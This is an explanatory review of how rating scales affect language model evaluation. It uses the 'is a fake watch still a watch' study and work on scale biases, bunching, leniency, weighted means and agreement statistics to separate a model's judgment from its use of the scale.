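# Rating scales and understanding in language model evaluation: binary questions as a control

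## What is a graded judgment task, and why can a low score mislead?

Researchers often test language models with graded judgment tasks, which ask the model to rate, for example, how toxic a comment is or how plausible a sentence is. They ask people the same questions and score the model by how closely its ratings match the human ones. The method comes from survey research and psychology. With language models, a low score can mislead because it has at least two possible causes. The model may have misjudged the material, or it may have judged the material well enough but used the scale badly. One common check is to ask again with only two possible answers.

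### The fake watch study

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, ran into this problem while testing whether language models can work out the meaning of adjective-noun combinations they have not seen before. They asked questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" A fake watch usually is still a watch, but a fake dollar bill usually isn't a dollar bill, so a fixed rule about the word "fake" can't answer both questions. The respondent has to know what faking changes about a thing and what a thing needs to still be a watch.

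The human ratings came from earlier work by the same three researchers, who crossed 102 nouns with twelve adjectives, kept the 798 combinations that made sense, and collected about a dozen ratings for each. Six of the adjectives, including fake, counterfeit and former, typically take a thing out of its category, and linguists call these privative. The other six, such as homemade and useful, typically leave it there and are called subsective. Raters chose between "Definitely not", "Probably not", "Unsure", "Probably yes" and "Definitely yes". A model is unlikely to have memorised answers for 180 of the combinations, because they never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text.

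The models saw five worked examples, one for each answer, and then got the same question and the same five answers. In one example, the answer to whether melted ice is still ice was "Probably not". Ross and colleagues computed the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers, rather than letting it write freely, and took the most likely answer as its rating. They also treated the five probabilities as a distribution, which they could compare with the spread of human answers.

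For that comparison they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. Write $p_k$ for the share of people who chose answer $k$, $q_k$ for the share of the model's probability on that answer, and $m_k$ for the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

which comes to 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

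The best model, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, had an average divergence of 0.17. Ross and colleagues counted a combination as reasonably human-like when the divergence was under 0.25, and the model met that cut-off on 75.3% of the 798 combinations. It failed on "homemade cat", with a divergence of 1.00, the worst possible. People spread their answers evenly from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", while the model put nearly everything on "Definitely yes".

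The models also used "Unsure" differently from people. In a smaller test on 28 combinations, people chose it 12.8% of the time, while Llama 3 70B Instruct never did. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without instruction training chose it every time, so its answers probably don't reflect judgments about the individual combinations.

On the privative adjectives, the study's main interest, Llama 3 70B Instruct averaged 0.26. It was the best model overall, but it did worse there than a flat guess, which gives each of the five answers a probability of one fifth and averages 0.20. The flat guess uses no knowledge of fakes, but it resembles people's answers because people disagree a good deal about these adjective-noun combinations.

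Ross and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they could not tell whether a model was struggling with the adjectives or with the scale. They kept five answers so that models and people would face the same task, and because the human judgments were clearly not all-or-nothing. But this assumes that a model can use a Likert scale (a set of ordered answers like this one), and they knew of no work showing that models in general can. They mention comparing how probable a model finds "a fake watch is a watch" and "a fake watch is not a watch" instead, but they distrust this method because language models sometimes ignore negation.

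Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) later asked, in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, whether analogy alone could produce the ratings. For example, if a counterfeit purse is a purse, then a counterfeit scarf is presumably a scarf. They wrote a program that answers only by analogy. On the combinations missing from C4, it averaged 0.25 against Llama's 0.17, so Llama's answers seem to need more than a lookup of similar cases. Ross (2025) draws the same conclusion in her doctoral dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*.

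The analogy paper also helps show what a good score would be. Fresh samples drawn from the original human answers differ from them by only 0.05 on average. But when 143 new participants tried to think of an analogy before rating 96 of the combinations, the answers based on an analogy differed from the original ratings by 0.16, close to Llama's 0.17 over the full set. The items and instructions weren't the same, so this doesn't show that the model matches people, but 0.17 looks less like a plain failure. The paper kept the five-point ratings as its standard of comparison and left the question about the scale open.

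### Judging an item and reporting the judgment

The fake watch question is a graded judgment task, which asks to what degree something holds and is scored against human ratings. Its rating scale is the ordered set of possible answers, including the labels at the ends. Here the scale consists of five phrases, but another task might use the numbers 1 to 7. Understanding here means only sensitivity to the property in question, whatever the answer format. A model understands "fake" in this sense if something in its processing tracks how far a fake watch still counts as a watch, or a fake crowd as a crowd.

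To rate an item, a model has to judge it and then convert that judgment into one of the answers on the scale. Scale use is the second step. A scale failure is an error in scale use despite a sound judgment.

The question in the 2024 paper's title is whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence. Most of the models answered "Definitely yes", while people leaned towards "Probably yes". The models could give that answer because they place artificial intelligence more firmly inside the category than people do, or because they place it about where people do but tend to pick the label at the end of the scale.

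The scoring can treat a small error of this kind as a large one, because Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers. If every person said "Probably yes" and a model put all its probability on "Definitely yes", the divergence would be 1.00, the same as if the model had put it all on "Definitely not". A model could therefore rank every combination as people do, but score near the bottom of the table because its answers were one step too high on the scale.

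Sometimes other evidence helps to locate the fault. In a further experiment Ross and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct write twelve short stories about each combination and then rate the combination within each story. For "homemade cat" it produced knitted and cardboard cats, and the divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.33. The five answers were the same as before, so the scale can't have been the whole obstacle. More likely the bare question had not brought to bear the sort of cat that people had in mind, which is trouble with judging. (The stories were no general cure: over all 798 combinations the share of human-like results fell to 61.4%.)

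The habits with "Unsure" look more like trouble using the scale, and they can change which model appears better. Ross and colleagues also ran a test with short contexts that settle the answer, such as one in which a "fake concert" exists only in a band's tax return. They accepted either "yes" answer when the context called for yes and either "no" answer when it called for no, and they marked "Unsure" as wrong. The strongest models did about as well as people. But Llama 2 70B Chat, which often answered "Unsure", scored lower than the smaller 13B version. Under a more lenient score, which accepted any rating within one standard deviation of the human average, the larger model scored higher.

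Ross and colleagues also note that a wide spread of human answers can come from a dozen people who are each quite sure but disagree with one another. A model's probabilities come from a single respondent, so even a model with good judgment and a good command of the scale might fail to match such a spread.

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology, has a formal version of the two-step picture. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among them, rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which splits each rating into separate parts:

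$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks answer $k$ over the answer just below it. On the right side, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard the question is to endorse, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, or general reluctance to flag anything, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for stepping up to answer $k$. If the right side is zero for one rater, that rater picks the two answers equally often. A second rater whose severity is one unit higher, judging the same comment with the same $\theta$, picks the upper answer only about 0.37 times as often as the lower one.

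The nine models together ordered the comments much as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.916 between their scores and human scores. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between their answers did not rise in order, as if "strongly agree" took less hatefulness than "agree". People can have this problem too, and the data set's genocide question had already been reduced to two classes because human raters handled its five answers badly.

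A high $\alpha$ in the equation could mean either that a rater reads the scale strictly or that the rater finds the comments less hateful, which would be a difference in judgment. Still, good ordering together with disordered thresholds is roughly what we would expect if models often judge better than they report.

A more direct approach holds the text fixed and changes only the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five current models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, using sixteen scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points, moved the average score by about a tenth of the full range and shifted roughly 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high).

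Jo and colleagues then tried detailed scoring rubrics. They reasoned that rubrics should shrink the shifts if vague criteria caused them, but not if the shifts arose in mapping judgments to numbers. The shifts persisted with the rubrics. Some of the movement is rounding, since a three-point scale has no value for a text that belongs at 0.7. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning reduced the effect in the open models. Even with these caveats, scale use remains a problem in 2026.

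### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe this kind of gap using a distinction between performance and competence that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still fail because she freezes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily explain away a model's successes but seldom give its failures the same scrutiny. Researchers disagree about whether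 the distinction suits language models at all. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when models fail, their competence is at fault.

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested some older models on a related task, judging whether a sentence with an added adjective still implies the sentence without it. ("The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that the thief was arrested.) The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 in its raw version and 18 after instruction training. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than chance, and about equally well for raw and instruction-trained versions. Dhar and colleagues note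 that this shows only that the information is present, not that a model uses it when it answers. The task had two possible answers, so a gap between the information in a model's internal states and its answers can appear without a rating scale.

### Why it matters which step failed

If a low score comes from how the model uses the rating scale, the researcher can keep the model and change the question, the answer format or the analysis of the existing numbers. If the model does not understand the property being rated, rewording the question will not help, and the researcher needs a different model or more training. Someone who confuses the two problems may retrain a model that was already good enough, or spend weeks adjusting prompts for a model that cannot do the task.

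Graded tasks can also distort comparisons between models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that the incidental demands of a test hinder weaker models more, much as they do young children. Ross and colleagues had the same worry about the smaller models in their study, which tend to be worse at following instructions. If they are right, a small model may score lower than a large one on a graded task partly because it is worse at using the scale, and the scores alone won't show how much of the difference this explains.

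A binary reformulation of a graded task offers only two answers, as in "Is a fake watch still a watch, yes or no?" This removes the middle answers, which a model might avoid or overuse. If a model does badly with five answers but well with two, there is some reason to suspect that the scale contributed to its low score.

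## How does a model turn a judgment into a number, and what goes wrong?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a question ends with "Answer with a number from 1 to 5", most of the probability usually goes to the tokens for those five numbers. The software running the model then picks one of them, in the simplest setting the most probable. A rating can go wrong in the probabilities or in the step that reduces them to a single number.

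### The printed rating and the weighted mean

Suppose that a model rates two items from 1 to 5, and these are its probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.85 |
| Item B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.70 |

The model prints 3 for both items, because 3 is the most probable answer each time. For item A, though, 60% of its probability is on 4 or 5. The probability-weighted mean takes this into account. If $q_k$ is the probability on answer $k$, the mean is

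$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k k\,q_k}{\sum_k q_k}$$

For item A this gives 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.85, and for item B it gives 3.70. (The denominator is 1 here, and matters only when some of the probability goes to tokens outside the scale.) Item A is therefore slightly higher when calculated from the probabilities, a difference the printed ratings don't show.

The software can also draw the answer at random according to the probabilities. It would then print 3 for item A in 40% of draws, and the average of many draws would approach 3.85. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely answers more common.

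Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five open models rate survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and speeches from congressional hearings for grandstanding, all from 1 to 9. Means weighted by the probability a model gave each number usually came closer to human judgments than the ratings it printed. But weighting helps little when a model is very confident, since putting 99% of the probability on one number makes the weighted mean almost equal to that number. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B ordered the texts about as well as Qwen 2.5 72B, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the human scores. Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 on a range from 0 to 1, against 0.13 for Qwen. Llama put so much of its probability on single numbers that weighting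 barely changed its ratings.

Weighted means are also hard to get from many commercial models because their providers show few of the probabilities or none. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the service returned only the twenty most probable tokens, and for most texts at least one of the nine numbers was missing. They also didn't have models reason in writing before answering, because earlier work had found that this can concentrate the probability on one answer.

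### Favourite numbers

A model may lean towards certain number tokens whatever it is rating. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking five small open models for random numbers. A model without this bias would give every number in the range the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model built for grading, leaned towards the highest numbers. Gemma 2 leaned towards both ends of the range, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral leaned towards 1.

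These preferences changed with the range of numbers allowed, and also when the instructions for a rating task came before the request for a random number. Correcting for a favourite number therefore requires measuring it for each task and range.

### Bunching

A model may bunch its ratings, putting most items on a few values and leaving the rest of the scale empty, because it favours certain numbers. In a study by Licht and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Round numbers are far more common than others in the text that models learn from. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent.

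The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to make bunching worse. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how four open models rated translation quality from 0 to 9 before and after this training. Their scores varied widely before it but crowded around 8 afterwards for most language pairs, even though the human scores were distributed quite differently from one pair to the next.

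Sato and colleagues measured the crowding with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when most values sit close to one point and a few lie far away. For English-to-German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. After the training, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Gemma was the extreme case, and in most comparisons the trained models agreed better with people despite the crowding. The raw models may have spread their scores out partly because they followed the instructions badly and gave somewhat random numbers, so a wide spread isn't evidence of good judgment.

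These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had already reported skewed ratings from models of that period. Newer models still give skewed ratings. The scores Jo and colleagues collected from five current models cluster at the midpoint of the scale and on whole numbers.

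### Leniency and severity

Raters can be lenient or severe, giving higher or lower ratings than the items deserve. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). About 60% received a 3, "Meets Expectations", and almost nobody received a 1, which is much like how human managers rate their staff.

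It is hard to call any rating wrong with labels like these, since nobody has defined what meeting expectations means. So Rilke and Sliwka also told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth of the executives, a 2 to the next fifth and so on, which means each rating should go to 20% of them. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%. Its average rating was even higher than with the vaguer labels.

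Models can also give ratings that are too low. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read about 10,000 comments that baseball fans had written after a game and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the experience. When the predictions were badly off, they were usually too low. Many of these fans had complained about queues or parking and still rated the day highly. The comment may not include the fan's overall verdict, in which case a low prediction is a reasonable reading of incomplete evidence and the scale contributes little to the error.

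The direction of the error depends a good deal on the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten recent models and found that each tended to rate either too high or too low, and in the same direction whether it was rating sentences for sentiment or for toxicity. This consistency suggests a habit in how each model uses scales, because there is no obvious reason why misjudging toxicity would push sentiment ratings in the same direction.

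### Compression

Compression means that the ratings differ less than the items do. Measuring it requires knowing independently how much the items differ, so in their second study Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality. A separate instance of the model then rated them without knowing the levels. On the ordinary five-point scale, one step up in quality raised the rating by 0.73 points. The fitted line runs from about 2.3 for the worst applications to the top of the scale for the best, so the compression was at the bottom. Part of it may have come from the writing stage, if the model produced mediocre applications when asked for terrible ones.

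Compressed ratings can also be correct. In a third study the model rated people who had typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each. It learned each worker's score on one random page, along with the average over all workers, which was 42.5%. Its ratings followed a simple rule almost exactly:

$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{score on the page}$$

A worker with 90% on the page therefore received a rating of about 67, and a worker with 10% received about 25. An unusually good or bad page is partly luck, so the best estimate of the worker's overall score is closer to the average. The model's ratings were close to those that Bayesian statistics recommends. The human supervisors in the original experiment had the same information but followed it far less consistently. Unlike the model, they also added about ten points when they knew the rating would decide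 the worker's bonus.

### Negative numbers

Some scales run from a negative number to a positive one. This suits a quality with opposite poles, such as sentiment, but toxicity runs from none to a lot. On a toxicity scale from -3 to 3, a harmless comment should get -3, but a rater may well give it 0, since 0 usually means "none".

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that models using this scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. If a model rates a harmless comment 0 on the original scale, the rating becomes a 4 after conversion, when it should be a 1. One such misreading in every ten comments would be enough to produce the whole error.

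Jo and colleagues saw a larger effect. When models could answer with any number on a scale centred on zero, they placed about half of the comments in the top third of the range, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues cite survey research that found a similar pattern in people, who use the lower half of a scale less when it runs from -5 to 5 than when it runs from 0 to 10. A reversed scale, with 1 as the best answer, might cause similar confusion, but neither experiment tested one.

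### Experiments that change only the scale

Shifting a scale's numbers can change how well a model's scores agree with people's, even when the number of points stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by comparing scales of 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. A model that used these five-point scales well would agree with people equally on each.

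In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and items from six existing tests. Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items on all three scales. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so a short scale did not force them to round.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is uniformly higher than the other. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

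The differences are small and the order of the scales changes between tests, so this is not clear evidence for recommending 0 to 5. The 0 to 100 scale worked best for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0 to 10 worked best for judging open-ended answers. The dip at 0 to 10 may not come from the models, which agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two. The male students agreed with one another noticeably less on it (0.836, against 0.904 on 0 to 5).

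Li and colleagues also checked how well each model's answers agreed across the three scales. On moral choices the average agreement was 0.958, close to perfect. On open-ended answers it was 0.740, and for the smallest model, Mistral 7B, it was only 0.479. Some of the disagreement is random noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, and those answers would have varied somewhat even on a single scale. This noise should be greatest where a model's judgment is uncertain, which would fit the low figures for the harder task and the smallest model.

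The October 2026 experiment by Jo and colleagues, which used sixteen scales, separates two effects of changing a scale. Numerical sensitivity is how far a score moves, and semantic sensitivity is how often a text changes category. If toxicity is scored from 0 to 1 and the range is cut into thirds, a small move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the text's category from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". The much larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves the text in the top category.

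Adding or removing negative numbers moved scores slightly less than other changes to the scale did, but changed the category of slightly more texts. Category changes depended most on the task. A change of scale put 29% to 40% of the toxicity ratings into a different category, against 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. If models simply failed to handle numbers, the three tasks should have been affected about equally. A scale seems to do more damage when the quality being rated is vague or fits the numbers badly.

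In Jo and colleagues' study, changing the number of points on the scale moved scores by 0.128 when models had to answer in whole numbers and by 0.068 when they could use decimals. About half of the shift therefore comes from rounding to whole numbers. The rest includes some random noise, because the open models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 1.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff used about 500 sentences for each of their two tasks, each rated by 10 to 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. For each task, they tested all 120 combinations of ten models, three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, -3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). After conversion to the 1 to 7 scale, the average rating from a combination differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. By this measure, current models use most scales well.

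Most of the exceptions involve toxicity. Changing the scale while keeping the model and the prompt shifted the mean toxicity rating by an average of 0.19 points and at most 0.93. Without the scale from -3 to 3, the average shift falls to 0.07. For sentiment, the average shift was 0.06.

The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, gave slightly smaller errors than the other two, averaging 0.44 points per sentence against 0.55. A small gain is almost inevitable because the human score is an average over many people, such as 4.4, and a model that can answer only in whole numbers can't match it.

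The choice of scale can also change which model looks best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. The models' results are close together, so small differences in how they use the scale are enough to reorder them.

The two October studies seem to disagree about how much the model matters because they measured different things. Jo and colleagues measured how far a model's scores move when the scale changes. This was similar for all their models, and the model explains less than 3% of the variation in their analysis. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who call the model the main source of variation, compared the scores with human ones and found that each model has its own tendency to rate high or low.

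### What reduces the errors

**Rating several items together.** Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate people in groups of three or five, since human raters are known to differentiate more when they compare. This helped little with the chief executives. The ratings spread out more, but the average rose again, and only 0.8% of executives were rated in the bottom fifth of the scale. It worked better with the job applications, where the average distance between the rating and the intended quality on the ordinary scale fell from 0.75 steps to about 0.51 when the model saw five applications at once.

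**Stating a target distribution.** The instruction to put a fifth of the items at each level failed with the executives, as described above. It worked for the job applications when the model rated five at once, and about 20% ended up at each level. But it hardly improved the accuracy of the individual ratings. A model can reach the right distribution by giving each application in a group of five a different number from 1 to 5, even if it assigns the numbers at random.

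In the typing study, the same instruction removed the leniency even though the model rated one worker at a time. The model had the average and spread of all the workers' scores, so it could calculate where the bottom fifth began. With the ordinary labels, it still gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating. This suggests that part of the apparent leniency comes from missing information about where each level starts.

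In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the trouble with the -3 to 3 scale was reduced by longer prompts that explained each point and gave examples. Jo and colleagues' rubrics did not help, perhaps because a rubric mostly explains the quality being rated rather than the numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human averages by more than a third, presumably because the ratings of lenient and severe models partly cancel out.

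Jo and colleagues found that more reasoning helped the three open models only slightly. Going from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning reduced the average shift of about 0.1 by 0.006 to 0.016. Qwen3.8 27B became less stable in one respect. Changing the number of points on the scale put 22.0% of texts into a different category, up from 19.1%.

Sato and colleagues tried to spread the scores out by raising the temperature, which reduced the bunching but did not reliably improve agreement with people. They also reweighted the scores to make their distribution more like the human one. For Mistral's ratings of English-to-German translations, kurtosis fell from 53 to 3.4, but the correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.20 to 0.15. For Llama, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.38. Changing the range, to 1 to 5 or 1 to 100 for example, helped more often, but the best range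 depended on the model and the task.

**Correcting for favourite numbers.** Asato and colleagues used their random-number test to correct the ratings. If $r_k$ is the probability of the number $k$ when the model is asked for a random number, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{q}_k \propto \frac{q_k}{r_k^{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Numbers that the model favours anyway lose probability, and the others gain.

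Suppose that the model picks 3 as a random number with probability 0.40 and each of the other four numbers with probability 0.15. For item A from the start of this section, the full-strength correction ($\lambda = 1$) changes the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.20, 0.47 and 0.33. The printed rating becomes 4, and the weighted mean rises from 3.85 to 4.13. Item B's printed rating also becomes 4, with a weighted mean of 3.97. The correction has removed the pull towards 3, but the weighted mean is still needed to tell the two items apart.

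The correction raised the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human scores for sentence similarity from 0.07 to 0.47. It did little for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose correlation was already 0.82.

The method failed when models rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. People most often gave a 4, while four of the five models gave most answers a 3. The models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction pushed the ratings further towards it. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. That may be right, but the result shows only that the random-number test missed whatever made the models favour 3.

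### Why a successful fix is evidence but not proof

If a fix improves the ratings, the model may have understood the items all along and only used the scale badly. How strongly the improvement supports this explanation depends on what the fix adds.

The correction for favourite numbers gives the best evidence because it treats every item in a task the same way, so it contains nothing about any particular pair of sentences. Asato and colleagues did use human scores to choose $\lambda$, but one number can't carry much information about more than a thousand pairs. So when the correction brings Llama's ordering much closer to the human one, the information must already have been in Llama's probabilities, hidden by a scale failure.

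Even so, Llama remained far behind Qwen after the correction, and the remaining gap could come from poor judgment or from a scale failure that the correction didn't fix. It is also possible that Llama's probabilities follow something simpler than similarity of meaning, such as the number of words two sentences share. The corrected ratings would then agree better with people's ratings without reflecting much understanding.

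Other fixes are harder to interpret because they may improve the judgment as well as its conversion into a number. A model that rates five job applications together can compare them, and may identify weaknesses it would have missed when rating one alone. More reasoning can improve its assessment of the item as well as its choice of number. Examples in a prompt can clarify what the researcher means by "toxic".

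Comparing gains across scales can sometimes help show whether a longer prompt clarified the concept or the numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that longer prompts improved toxicity ratings largely on the scale from -3 to 3. If the examples had taught the models what toxicity is, the ratings should have improved about as much on the other three scales. They didn't, so the longer prompts probably worked mainly by explaining the numbers.

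The results for the baseball comments are less clear. Hong and colleagues added an instruction not to penalize small complaints too heavily when the overall tone was positive, and the share of GPT-4.1's predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%. The instruction could equally have changed how the model judged the fan's day or how it converted that judgment into a number. The higher score doesn't show which, though Hong and colleagues describe the change as correcting a bias in how the model reads. Most of the error remained, and it depended heavily on the comment. For clearly positive comments, 83% to 86% of predictions were within one point, compared with 42% to 44% for comments that mentioned something going wrong.

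The same three researchers raised this problem in an earlier paper, *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026). They used printed ratings and could not fully separate a model's avoidance of the ends of the scale from a real difference between what fans write and how they rate. They suggest rescoring the comments with weighted means or pairwise comparisons. If the predictions were then no longer too low, the scoring method would be the likely cause.

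## What can be learned by re-analysing the numeric answers?

A researcher who suspects a scale failure can check for some kinds without asking the model anything new. Some statistics get worse if a model rates every item two points too high, while others depend only on whether it puts the items in the right order. If a model's ratings are far from the human ones but in nearly the same order, the fault is probably in how it uses the scale.

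### Four statistics

Write $h_i$ for the mean human rating of item $i$, $m_i$ for the model's rating, and $n$ for the number of items. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of ratings follow a straight line. With $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ for the two averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

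The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual version, applies the same formula to ranks instead of ratings, with tied items sharing the average of their ranks.

To compute the AUC, the researcher splits the items by human rating into a high group and a low group, then compares the model's ratings for every pair of one high and one low item. A pair scores 1 if the model rates the high item higher, ½ if it rates the two equally, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average score, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

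A shift adds the same amount to every rating. A stretch multiplies every rating by the same positive number, which squeezes the ratings together if the number is below 1. An order-preserving distortion can move ratings unevenly, as long as no two items swap places or become equal.

| | Shift | Stretch | Order-preserving distortion | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes with the distance moved |
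| Pearson correlation | Same | Same | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Rank correlation | Same | Same | Same | Usually falls |
| AUC | Same | Same | Same | Moves towards 0.5 if high and low items tie |

### Six items and three models

Suppose that people give six items mean ratings of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale. The first three are the low items and the last three the high ones. Three models rate the same items:

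| | Ratings, in the same order | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Rank | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0, 5.2, 5.4, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 | 1.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1.67 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model C | 4, 6, 2, 4, 2, 6 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Model A's only failure is in how it uses the scale. Each of its ratings is 4.8 plus a fifth of the human rating, so its ratings are both shifted and compressed. Its error of 1.87 is barely lower than the 2.00 a model would get by answering 4 every time, and it is higher than Model B's, even though B gives the same rating to four items that people easily tell apart. The correlations and the AUC rank A correctly. Llama's ratings of the campaign advertisements in Licht and colleagues' study showed a milder form of the same scale failure.

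A researcher who needs ratings on the human scale can undo the distortion by subtracting 4.8 from A's answers and multiplying by 5. This also multiplies any random error by 5, so it works well only if small differences between the model's answers are reliable. The researcher has to estimate both numbers from items with human ratings, and should check the result on other items.

The Pearson correlation can still be low because a model uses the scale unevenly, even if its judgment is good. If a model answered 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 7.0, with the items in the right order, its Pearson correlation would be only 0.68. Its rank correlation and AUC would both be 1.

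No statistic can recover differences that are missing from a model's answers. Model B's AUC is below 1 because it gave the fourth item, which is a high one, the same 5 as the three low items. Perhaps B did not distinguish the fourth item from the other three, or perhaps it did and the difference was lost in rounding. The weighted means described in the previous section can sometimes show which, as can repeated sampling. In a study of word ratings, *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) found that the average of five random draws correlated better with human ratings than the single most probable answer did. This held for all ten models, though the gain was small, at about 0.03.

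The AUC also ignores the order within each group. A model that rated the six items 3, 2, 1, 7, 6 and 5 would have an AUC of 1 but a rank correlation of only 0.54. The order within groups matters in a graded judgment task, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### What the AUC predicts about a forced choice

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from signal detection theory. In this theory, each item produces an impression of strength $x$ in the respondent, who says yes if $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The hit rate is the share of high items that get a yes, and the false alarm rate is the share of low items that do. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as $t$ drops and both rates rise from 0 to 1.

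The area under this curve is the hit rate averaged over all false alarm rates. This amounts to placing the threshold at the strength of a randomly chosen low item, asking how often a high item exceeds it, and averaging over the low items. If $f_L$ is the distribution of strengths among the low items, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int P(x_H > t)\, f_L(t)\, dt = P(x_H > x_L)$$

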